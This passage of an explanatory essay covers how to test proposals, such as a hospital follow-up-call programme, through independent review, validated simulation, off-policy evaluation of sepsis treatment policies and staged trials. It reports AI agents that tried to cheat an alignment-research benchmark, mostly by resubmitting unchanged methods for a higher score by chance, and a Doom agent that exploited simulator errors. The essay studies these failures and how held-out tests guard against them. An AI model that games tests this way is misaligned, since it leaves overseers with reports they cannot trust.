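After the model endorsed the calls and predicted that readmissions would fall from 15% to 12%, the hospital group's chance of success was at most 31%. Agreement from a similar model whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's would raise that chance to only 38%, while agreement from an independent reviewer of the same quality would raise it to 64%.

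The group could ask two people to review the plan, perhaps a statistician and a doctor from a hospital that won't make the calls. Neither should report to the manager who favours the programme or to anyone whose staff would grow if it went ahead. The group gives them a plain description of the calls, along with descriptions of two other programmes in the same format, and leaves out the model's prediction and reasoning. It also gives them discharge and readmission dates and records of earlier telephone contacts, with the patients' names removed.

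Each reviewer then writes down an expected readmission rate before the group shows them the 12%. If they used the earlier rough calculation, in which the calls could prevent at most 16 to 25 readmissions per 1,000 patients, their rate would be no lower than 12.5% to 13.4%.

The statistician's job is to show that the rate would have fallen without the calls, for example because the 15% came from an unusually bad winter, and the doctor's is to show that too few of the readmissions are preventable. In a new conversation that doesn't mention the prediction, a model from another company can search for trials in which a single call failed. Someone must then look up each trial it reports. If it finds the trial by Yiadom and colleagues, in which a single call made no clear difference to readmissions, that trial is a specific objection to the 12% and is equally valid whichever model found it.

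Finding the assumption behind the difference between the reviewers' 13% and the model's 12% is more useful than averaging the two figures, which would hide it. If the model's estimate was based on half of the readmissions being preventable and the doctor's on 28%, two doctors who haven't seen either figure can each review the same 100 randomly chosen readmissions. This sample would usually give the preventable share to within about 9 percentage points, enough to tell 28% from 50%. The two doctors may still both tend to call too many cases preventable, and old records can't show whether a phone call would have prevented any of the readmissions.

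## When can a simulation stand in for a trial?

A simulation computes what a proposal would do in a model of the world. It can replace a trial if the model's predictions have been compared with real results for the same kind of question and were accurate enough for the decision. Engineers can often establish this for a model of a metal implant. It is much harder to establish for a model of how a nurse's call affects readmissions, although a simulation can show whether the nurses would have time to make the calls.

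### Verification and validation

Verification tests whether the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation tests whether the equations describe the world. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies both tests to medical devices.

Suppose a program simulates a fall from 20 metres using gravity alone. The equations give a time of 2.02 seconds, so the program passes verification if it gives the same answer. A dropped stone will take about that long, but a feather will take far longer because of air resistance, which the equations leave out. The simulation is valid for stones but not for feathers, and better code for the same equations wouldn't change that.

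Engineers often tune a model by adjusting uncertain settings, such as friction, until its output matches measurements. That match is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because a model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any data. The FDA's 2024 webinar therefore defines validation as a comparison with data not used to build the model.

The FDA asks manufacturers to start with a precise question, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load, rather than a broad one like whether the device is safe. Manufacturers then rate the risk of relying on the simulation, which depends on how much other evidence they have and how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient. Riskier uses call for stricter tests of the simulation. One physical sample might be enough to validate a low-risk use, while a high-risk use might need enough samples for a statistical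 comparison.

The FDA's guidance (2023) covers only models based on known principles, such as the laws of physics. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), in effect since 23 July 2026, uses similar risk ratings for drugs. It also covers machine learning and models that simulate many interacting individuals (agent-based models). Neither document sets a general pass mark, so developers and regulators must judge each case.

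### How a search exploits a simulator's errors

A simulator that predicts ordinary behaviour well can still fail when someone uses it to search for the best plan. The search tries thousands of plans and keeps the ones with the highest scores, and some of those score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, documented this with the video game Doom. They trained a neural network to imitate a scene in which the player tries to survive monsters' fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation and moved it to the real game. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to about 2,100. The network generated each moment partly at random, and the researchers varied the amount of randomness.

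| Randomness setting | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the least random version of the simulator, the agent got an almost perfect score. In the real game, it did slightly worse than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. The trained agent had found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs disappear. These tricks exploited errors in the network, so they didn't work in the real game.

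More randomness made the tricks unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. At the best setting, it scored 1,092 outside the simulator, well above the 750 that counts as solving the task. But scores in the simulator fell steadily as the randomness rose, so anyone choosing by those scores alone would have picked the worst agent.

Simulators based on the laws of physics have the same problem, because their settings are never exactly right. Let J(θ, ξ) be how well plan θ does when the physical settings are ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over n randomly chosen settings. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimisation bias as

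E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)]

The first term is the expected simulator score of the plan that scores best in the simulator, and the second is the highest average score that any plan can really achieve. The difference is never negative, which is the optimizer's curse again.

Suppose plan A scores 12 on a smooth floor and 8 on a rough one, plan B does the reverse, and the two floors are equally common. Both plans average 10, but a search on one simulated floor will find a plan that scores 12, so the bias is 2. If the search uses two randomly chosen floors, they will be the same half the time, and the best plan will score 12. Otherwise both plans will average 10. The expected best score is then 11, and the bias falls to 1.

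### Making a simulator harder to exploit

Varying the simulator's settings during training can produce controllers that work well on real devices. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers for two laboratory devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained with a single set of settings solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed every pole trial and all but two of the ball trials. Controllers trained with many different masses, frictions and delays mostly worked on the real devices without further training.

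Varying the simulated conditions helps only if the variations include something close to the real ones. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot. The published recording of the robot contains 10,000 time steps and no falls. Singh trained new simulators on that recording, then trained walking controllers inside them. At most 0.2% of the 512 simulated runs ended in a fall. In a separate physics simulator, the same controllers fell in all 80 runs. The learned simulators almost never predicted falls because they had none to learn from.

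Testing plans in a second simulator that wasn't used to produce them, as Singh did, is an easy way to find plans that depend on the first simulator's errors. It can't reveal errors that both simulators share, and Singh didn't test the controllers on a real robot. Muratore and colleagues built a similar check into training. They tested each controller under simulated settings it hadn't trained on, and kept training new ones until the estimated loss of performance was small enough.

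It also matters which predictions someone tests. Singh made 18 altered copies of the published simulator by briefly training it on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that mostly failed to walk. The best way to rank the simulators was to take a controller already known to walk, run it inside each one and see how well it followed commands. This was a secondary result for one robot and closely related simulators. Still, by the same reasoning, a hospital simulator should reproduce the results of past trials before anyone uses it to predict a new one.

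Simulations tend to be more reliable for comparing plans than for predicting how well each will do. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested robot arms and found that every controller succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. It concludes that success rates in simulation are an upper bound on real ones but that comparisons between controllers carry over. However, the gap varied by up to 22 points between controllers, so a small lead in simulation could disappear on the real robot.

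Newer simulators that generate video have a similar optimistic bias, since they sometimes show a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though it measured this against another simulator rather than a real robot.

### Simulated people

A language model can also play a participant in an experiment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, with and without each message. They took the difference between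 the average answers as the predicted effect.

The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They also stayed accurate for studies that weren't public when the model's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from that data.

But predicted effects can correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that in the version of the study later published in *Nature*, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The model could therefore help someone choose which messages to test, but not decide whether the best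 one is worth its cost.

Simulated participants may also show effects where real people show none. *Can AI replace human subjects?* repeated 154 psychological experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects, but also produced statistically significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none.

If those figures applied to readmission programmes, a significant result from simulated patients would be almost no evidence that a programme works. It would multiply the odds of success by 76/71.6, or 1.06, raising a 10% chance to less than 11%. The predicted size of an effect could still be informative, as the correlation of 0.85 suggests.

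### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that has been given a lot of information about a real person and answers as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, thinking skills and background. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and the researchers compared each person's answers with the twin's.

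Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, where the gap is divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The correlation shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
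| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' 75% accuracy is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers get. Adding the hundreds of extra questions to the 14 demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy, though it did improve the correlation. The twins' average answers differed from the real averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten people.

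An earlier study of the same twins reported that they matched people's answers 88% as consistently as people repeated their own. Peng and colleagues object that the study used well-known experiments, which may have been in the model's training data, and didn't compare the twins with simpler methods. Their new studies found that the twins relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed political biases and answered more rationally than people do.

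*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results with a long-running survey, the LISS panel. The researchers gave models people's background details and answers from before 2023, then tested the models on later answers. This brought the overall spread of the models' answers closer to the real spread, especially on stable matters such as values. Predictions for individuals were still poor, and the models didn't reproduce which answers tend to occur together in the same person. A simulated hospital might therefore have the right number of patients who live alone and the right number who miss appointments, but the wrong number who do both.

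A model can predict average effects well and still fail to predict individuals. Suppose it overstates everyone's trust in doctors by one point, whether or not they see a message. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels that error, but the error remains in a prediction of a single person's trust.

A safer use of simulated people is to combine them with real ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies methods that add a model's predictions to a randomised experiment. In a simple version, the model predicts an effect of 6 points for both a large simulated group and the real participants, but the measured effect among the real participants is 3. The researchers correct for the model's exaggeration by subtracting the 3-point difference from its prediction for the simulated group, and report an effect of 3 points.

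The predictions make the estimate more precise only if they track individual differences. If their correlation with people's actual outcomes is r, they can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction r². For twins with a correlation of 0.2, that is 4%, so an experiment that needs 1,000 people without the predictions would still need about 960 with them.

### From a message to a policy

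In a survey experiment, the model is given the same text as the participants and predicts what they will say a few minutes later. A policy's effect, however, depends on what people do over months, as well as on staff, money and how everyone else reacts.

Suppose 50% of patients say they would phone the clinic before going to hospital, and a message from a nurse raises that share to 60%. A language model might predict this increase fairly well. But perhaps only a third of the patients who say they would phone would actually do so, and the extra calls might leave others waiting on hold. Some of the patients who got through would need a hospital bed anyway. The model has no measurements of these later steps in this hospital group, and an error in estimating any of them would change the predicted readmission rate.

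Field experiments are a closer test of policy prediction because they measure real behaviour. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), language models predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but did worse on complex social issues. Such predictions are useful for deciding what to try first, but a model can predict an experiment's main conclusion correctly without predicting the size of the effect, such as whether readmissions would fall by three points or by a tenth of a point.

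### Small models as stand-ins

AI researchers often test ideas on small models because experiments on large ones are slow and expensive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion adjustable connections. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, so the agents could make many.

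A search like this can exploit the tests just as the Doom agent exploited its simulator. The researchers therefore scored each method on three to five different tests of the same fault and kept another test hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the result on the hidden test. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The researchers also detected attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

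The researchers then applied a leading method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden test held for all ten. This is good evidence that the methods don't work only on one small model. But going from 2 billion connections to a trillion is a 500-fold increase, equivalent to about four successive increases of 4.7 times, and success after one such increase is weak evidence of success after four. The study also didn't test whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks.

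The study's agents also searched for methods directly on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion connections. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. These experiments suggest that the search works on large models. They don't show that a method found on a small model will work on a large one, because nobody tested that. The 65% may also be somewhat too high, because it is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit that guided the search.

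### Simulating the phone calls

A staffing plan is well suited to simulation because the hospital group knows most of the rules and can measure the rest. Suppose the group discharges 40 patients each weekday and 10 each weekend day, or 220 a week. Each call takes a nurse 15 minutes, including notes and failed attempts. The language model's plan has two nurses each spend six hours a day on calls from Monday to Friday. They could make 240 calls a week, so the plan appears to work.

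But the calls are due on the third day after discharge, so patients who leave on Wednesday and Thursday are due on Saturday and Sunday, when nobody is calling. A simulation of one week gives this result:

| Day | Newly due, including the weekend's | Waiting | Made | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 120 | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 82 | 48 | 34 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Thursday | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
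| Friday | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the nurses first call the patients who have waited longest, 130 of the 220 calls (59%) are late. The group can reject this plan without phoning anyone. It can also find a better plan, which is to spread the same nurses' hours over seven days. That would be enough because no more than 40 calls fall due on any day. Someone can verify the program by working through a week by hand, as in the table. The group can validate it by timing a few hundred real calls and checking whether the program predicts the next fortnight's backlog.

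The same program can't show that the calls prevent readmissions, because the programmer has to supply that effect as an input. If the programmer assumes that calls prevent 20% of readmissions, the simulated rate falls from 15% to 12%, and if they assume no effect, it stays at 15%. Simulating a million patients makes either result more precise but doesn't test the assumption behind it.

The group could estimate the missing number by having a language model play the patients, but simulated participants often show effects that real people don't. To validate that estimate, the group would need to compare readmissions among similar real patients who did and didn't get the calls.

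## What can past records show about a policy nobody has followed?

Past records can show how accurate a forecast was, if the forecast didn't affect the event. They are much less useful for judging a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do in each case, because they contain the results of other people's choices. They help only where somebody happened to act as the new policy would require. If the policy involves many decisions in a row, there may be almost no cases where somebody made all of them that way.

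### Forecasts that can't change the weather

A hurricane takes the same path whatever anyone predicts, so checking a forecast only requires comparing it with what the storm did. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports such a comparison for Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific storms up to 6 September 2026 in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google DeepMind's model predicted the storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

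The same records can test a forecasting method that didn't exist when the storms happened. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model badly underestimated the strength of storms. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, and when they applied it to the 2025 storms, the error fell to a third of its original size. This is a legitimate test because a different forecast wouldn't have changed how strong the storms were. But the developers already knew about the fault they were correcting, so new storms will be a fairer test.

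A forecast's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path shifted erratically between runs while the official forecast moved steadily east. Officials deciding whether to evacuate people may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast. Past records can also show how accurate a forecast was more directly than they can show whether an earlier evacuation would have saved lives, because evacuating people changes what happens to them.

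### Reweighting past decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different policy would have done. The basic method, importance sampling, weights each past case by the probability that the new policy would have made the recorded choice, divided by the probability that the old policy would have made it.

Suppose nurses at one of the hospital group's hospitals have already phoned a quarter of the frail patients and a tenth of the others. The proposed policy is to phone every frail patient and nobody else. The invented records cover 1,000 patients, of whom 150 (15%) returned within 30 days.

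| Patients | Number | Returned | Weight | Returned, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail, called | 100 | 18 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 72 |
| Frail, not called | 300 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Others, called | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Others, not called | 540 | 54 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 60 |

The 100 frail patients who got a call stand in for all 400 frail patients, so each counts four times. The weighted total is 132 returns, which gives an estimated readmission rate of 13.2% under the new policy.

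When each case involves several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. For N cases, with outcome Rᵢ in case i, the estimate is

V = (1/N) × Σ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = Π [new(aₜ | sₜ) / old(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here sₜ is what the records contain about the patient at decision t, aₜ is the action taken, and "new" and "old" are the two policies' probabilities of taking that action.

Like other causal methods that use ordinary records, this method gives the right answer on average if people sometimes took each action the new policy would require, in the same circumstances, and if the records include every reason for the past choices that also affected the outcome. Suppose the nurses recorded only answered calls, healthier people answer more often, and the calls have no effect. The estimate would still be 13.2%, but the real rate under the new policy would be 15%.

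Even when both conditions hold, the reweighted records contain less information than the same number of equally weighted records would. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. In the example it is 1,000²/2,267, or about 441. With so few cases, the apparent fall from 15% to 13.2% could be due to chance.

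### Why long treatments use up the data

Suppose a new policy recommends one particular action at each decision, and clinicians choose that action half the time. Over ten successive decisions, 1 in 1,024 records (0.5¹⁰) would match the policy throughout. Of 10,000 records, about 10 can be used to evaluate the policy, and the rest have a weight of zero.

| Agreement at each decision | Records out of 10,000 that follow the policy for all ten |
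|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 1,074 |
| 90% | 3,487 |

If two of those 10 patients died, the true death rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. Unequal weights make the estimate even less certain. If nine records have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 9, the effective sample size is 18²/90, or 3.6.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the best long-term result, to produce a treatment policy for sepsis. Of the 3,855 patients in the hospital records used for testing, an average of only 25 had received the treatment that the policy recommended at every step. Even a policy that always chose doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

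Those 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. The longer patients stay, the more chances their doctors have to depart from the policy, so mostly short-stay patients remain in the evaluation.

Some versions of importance sampling reduce random error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This introduces some bias, but when Gottesman and colleagues divided by N, they got estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range.

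### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The best dose of each is uncertain, and practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned a dosing policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital.

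The system sorts patients into 750 groups according to 48 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of doses. In training, it gained 100 points when a patient survived and lost 100 when a patient died. The researchers built 500 versions, chose the one that most reliably appeared to outperform the doctors, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Because the test used separate data, choosing among 500 versions shouldn't have inflated the final estimate.

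That estimate was 84.5 points for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Digital Health's *Imperial College scientists create AI system to help treat sepsis* (2018) reported that 98% of the time, the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors'. No doctor had followed the system's advice, so any such figure had to be estimated from records.

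The estimated benefit is suspiciously large. A score of 84.5 implies a death rate of 8% at most, while 16.4% of the patients in the test hospitals died. The researchers noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed. Given that record, the estimate was more likely to come from an error in the evaluation than from a policy that halves deaths by adjusting doses of existing drugs.

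Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, identified a warning sign in the published results, where a policy of never giving either treatment also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same thing with one of their estimators. The only records that match a no-treatment policy are those of patients who got no treatment, and most patients whom doctors leave untreated aren't very ill.

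Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited in a similar way, because hard cases dropped out of its evaluation but stayed in the doctors'. Suppose that 5% of 80 mildly ill patients die and 60% of 20 severely ill patients die, for an overall rate of 16%. If a new policy agrees with the doctors on the mildly ill patients, but the doctors treated no severely ill patient as it recommends, its estimated death rate is 5%, because only the mildly ill patients count. The estimate would still be 5% even if the policy were terrible for severely ill patients.

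In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-treatment policy but not for their own. They argued that if the evaluation had favoured untreated patients, the system would have learned to recommend no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This is a good answer to the claim that the AI Clinician avoids treating people, but it doesn't show that the estimate of 84.5 is accurate, because the same method had scored an obviously bad policy above the doctors' own.

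They also noted that they had excluded rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 groups, at least 5% of the doctors' past choices matched the system's recommendation. Excluding rare treatments protects patients from bizarre advice, but 5% agreement is low for an evaluation. If 5% of choices matched at each decision, only one record in 8,000 would match for three decisions in a row. For the evaluation, the researchers gave the policy a 1% chance of departing from its advice, so that no record had a weight of exactly zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, a single disagreement makes a record count about 1/2,400 as much as an agreement would.

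Other evidence for the system is weaker than it looks. Patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate, and deaths rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, which can produce the pattern whatever the policy recommends. The 2019 reply added that a simulation built from the records predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatment, so the match provides little evidence of how they would do under the AI Clinician's.

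One of the weaker criticisms came from Jeter and colleagues, who built their own version of the system and showed a patient for whom it recommended nothing during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 sicker patients, and that one patient proves little. They were right that the case doesn't establish how the original would have behaved. But Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same tendency in their own policies, which often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had been treated aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which had almost no recorded results.

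The resulting policy can also depend on how patients are sorted into groups. When Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly sorted the same patients into 100 groups, each time from a different random starting point, the later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. When recommendations for a patient conflict, at most one can be the best.

Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, worked with Gottesman on both the 2018 analysis and a later set of recommendations. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advise readers to ask whether the system had all the information that influenced doctors' decisions, how many records count towards the result, and whether the policy will behave as intended in use. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice.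 More past records match a policy when it differs only slightly from what doctors already do.

### Combining a model with the weights

A doubly robust estimator can reduce the random error in importance sampling. It begins with a model that predicts each patient's outcome under the new policy, then uses the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes. For a single decision, the estimate is

V = (1/N) × Σ [m(sᵢ) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

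where m is the predicted outcome under the new policy and q is the predicted outcome for the action that was actually taken.

In the phone call example, suppose a model predicts that 20% of frail patients will return if a nurse calls them, and that 10% of the others will return without a call. For 400 frail patients and 600 others, the predicted total is 140 returns. Among the 100 frail patients who got a call, the model predicted 20 returns and there were 18. Each of those patients has a weight of 4, so the correction is 4 × (−2), or −8. The prediction for the others was exactly right, so it needs no correction. The corrected total is 132, the same as before, even though the model was wrong about the frail patients.

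The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. But when there are few matching records, the correction is unreliable and the result depends heavily on the model. Gottesman and colleagues used a model that was far too optimistic. It valued their sepsis policy at about 70 on a scale where 50 meant that nobody died. The policy then looked better than the doctors in a doubly robust estimate, but this advantage vanished when they used the weights alone.

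An unrecorded difference between patients, such as the better health of those who answer the phone, can make both parts wrong in the same direction.

### Starting vasopressin sooner

A later study made the evaluation easier by considering a single yes-or-no choice. Doctors normally begin treating septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, with the vasopressor norepinephrine. They may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little evidence about when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to do so from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

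The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Importance sampling favoured the rule. In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

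This effect is smaller and more believable than the AI Clinician's, and it comes from a much broader set of hospitals. But the rule still differs greatly from what doctors do. Even among patients who got vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% got it in the hour the rule recommended.

The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It was no longer statistically significant when they divided time into two-hour rather than one-hour blocks, or when they weighted the rule's goals, such as survival and blood pressure, equally. When they gave later outcomes somewhat less weight, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval that included 1, or no effect.

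Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. The calculation uses a ratio of risks, not odds. Because deaths were common, the square root of the odds ratio is a reasonable approximation, which gives 0.9. The inverse is RR = 1.11, and

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and survival by a ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

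An unmeasured factor wouldn't have to be very strong to reach those figures, and an E-value can't be used to determine whether such a factor exists. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. An attentive team might control the infection faster and also start vasopressin earlier, and the researchers mention closer attention as a possible explanation.

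The researchers also tested for an association that shouldn't exist, between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block. They found no significant link, but the interval, 0.94 to 1.44, was wide enough to include a spurious association as large as the reported benefit. The test is therefore only modestly reassuring.

### Have doctors tried these policies on patients?

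No randomised trial of the AI Clinician or of the learned vasopressin rule seems to have reported results by early December 2026. The AI Clinician has had some testing beyond past records. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "passive evaluation" of the system in a working hospital. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* reports that a retrained version did better on a set of safety scenarios, and that 40 doctors worked with an AI adviser in a simulated intensive-care unit. None of these tests can show whether following the system's advice helps more patients survive.

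According to AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a second hospital study was meant to run the system in real time with 64 participants, but its status is unknown and its registration hasn't changed since February 2023. Meanwhile, researchers continue to produce new policies from old records. In August, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) published one for steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*.

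Some randomised trials have tested simpler treatment strategies that resemble the learned policies. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* describes a trial that compared early vasopressors and restricted fluids with more initial fluid and later vasopressors. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors* reports similar survival at 90 days, although fewer patients in the early-vasopressor group had fluid on the lungs (0.6% against 5.0%). The AI Clinician also tended to recommend vasopressors and less fluid, so the result makes a large benefit from its advice less likely. The trial doesn't rule out such a benefit, because it compared two general strategies, while the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient.

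Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*. A closer test, listed in BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* with 2,050 participants, is comparing lower and higher thresholds for adding the drug. The lower threshold is a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while the learned rule typically started vasopressin at 0.2. The main data collection was due to finish in July 2026, but no results seem to be available yet. Better outcomes with the lower threshold would support starting early, but they wouldn't show that the learned rule is better than a fixed threshold.

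### Better records for the phone calls

The hospital group has an easier problem than the sepsis researchers had, because each patient needs only one decision. If nurses at one hospital have already been making calls, the main difficulty is that they may have chosen whom to phone for reasons they didn't record.

The group could look for calls that didn't happen for reasons unrelated to the patients, such as a nurse's sick leave. It would compare everyone due for a call on those days with everyone due on similar days when the nurse was at work, whether or not they answered. If 600 patients were due on days without a nurse and several thousand on ordinary days, the difference in readmission rates would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so even the full predicted fall from 15% to 12% would be barely detectable.

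## How is a proposal tried in stages?

If the hospital group can't tell from old records whether a nurse's call prevents readmissions, it has to call some patients and compare their readmission rate with that of similar patients it didn't call. It can limit the damage from a bad proposal by starting where a mistake would do the least harm and expanding the test only after a good result at each stage. The table lists the usual stages, with stopping rules invented for the phone-call example.

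| Stage | Question | The group stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Does the software work on live cases? | More than 5% of its call lists are late or contain a serious error |
| Small pilot | Do the calls do obvious harm? | A call leads any patient to put off urgent care |
| Randomised trial | Do the calls reduce readmissions? | Interim results cross a limit for harm or benefit fixed in advance |
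| Gradual extension | Do the calls still work in other hospitals? | Hospitals that have started do no better than those still waiting |
| Monitoring | Do the calls keep working? | Called patients no longer do better than a small uncalled group |

The group should write down each rule before the stage begins, because someone who has spent months on a programme can find an excuse for almost any disappointing result.

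### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who make decisions. Its wrong answers do no harm because nobody acts on them. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model this way.

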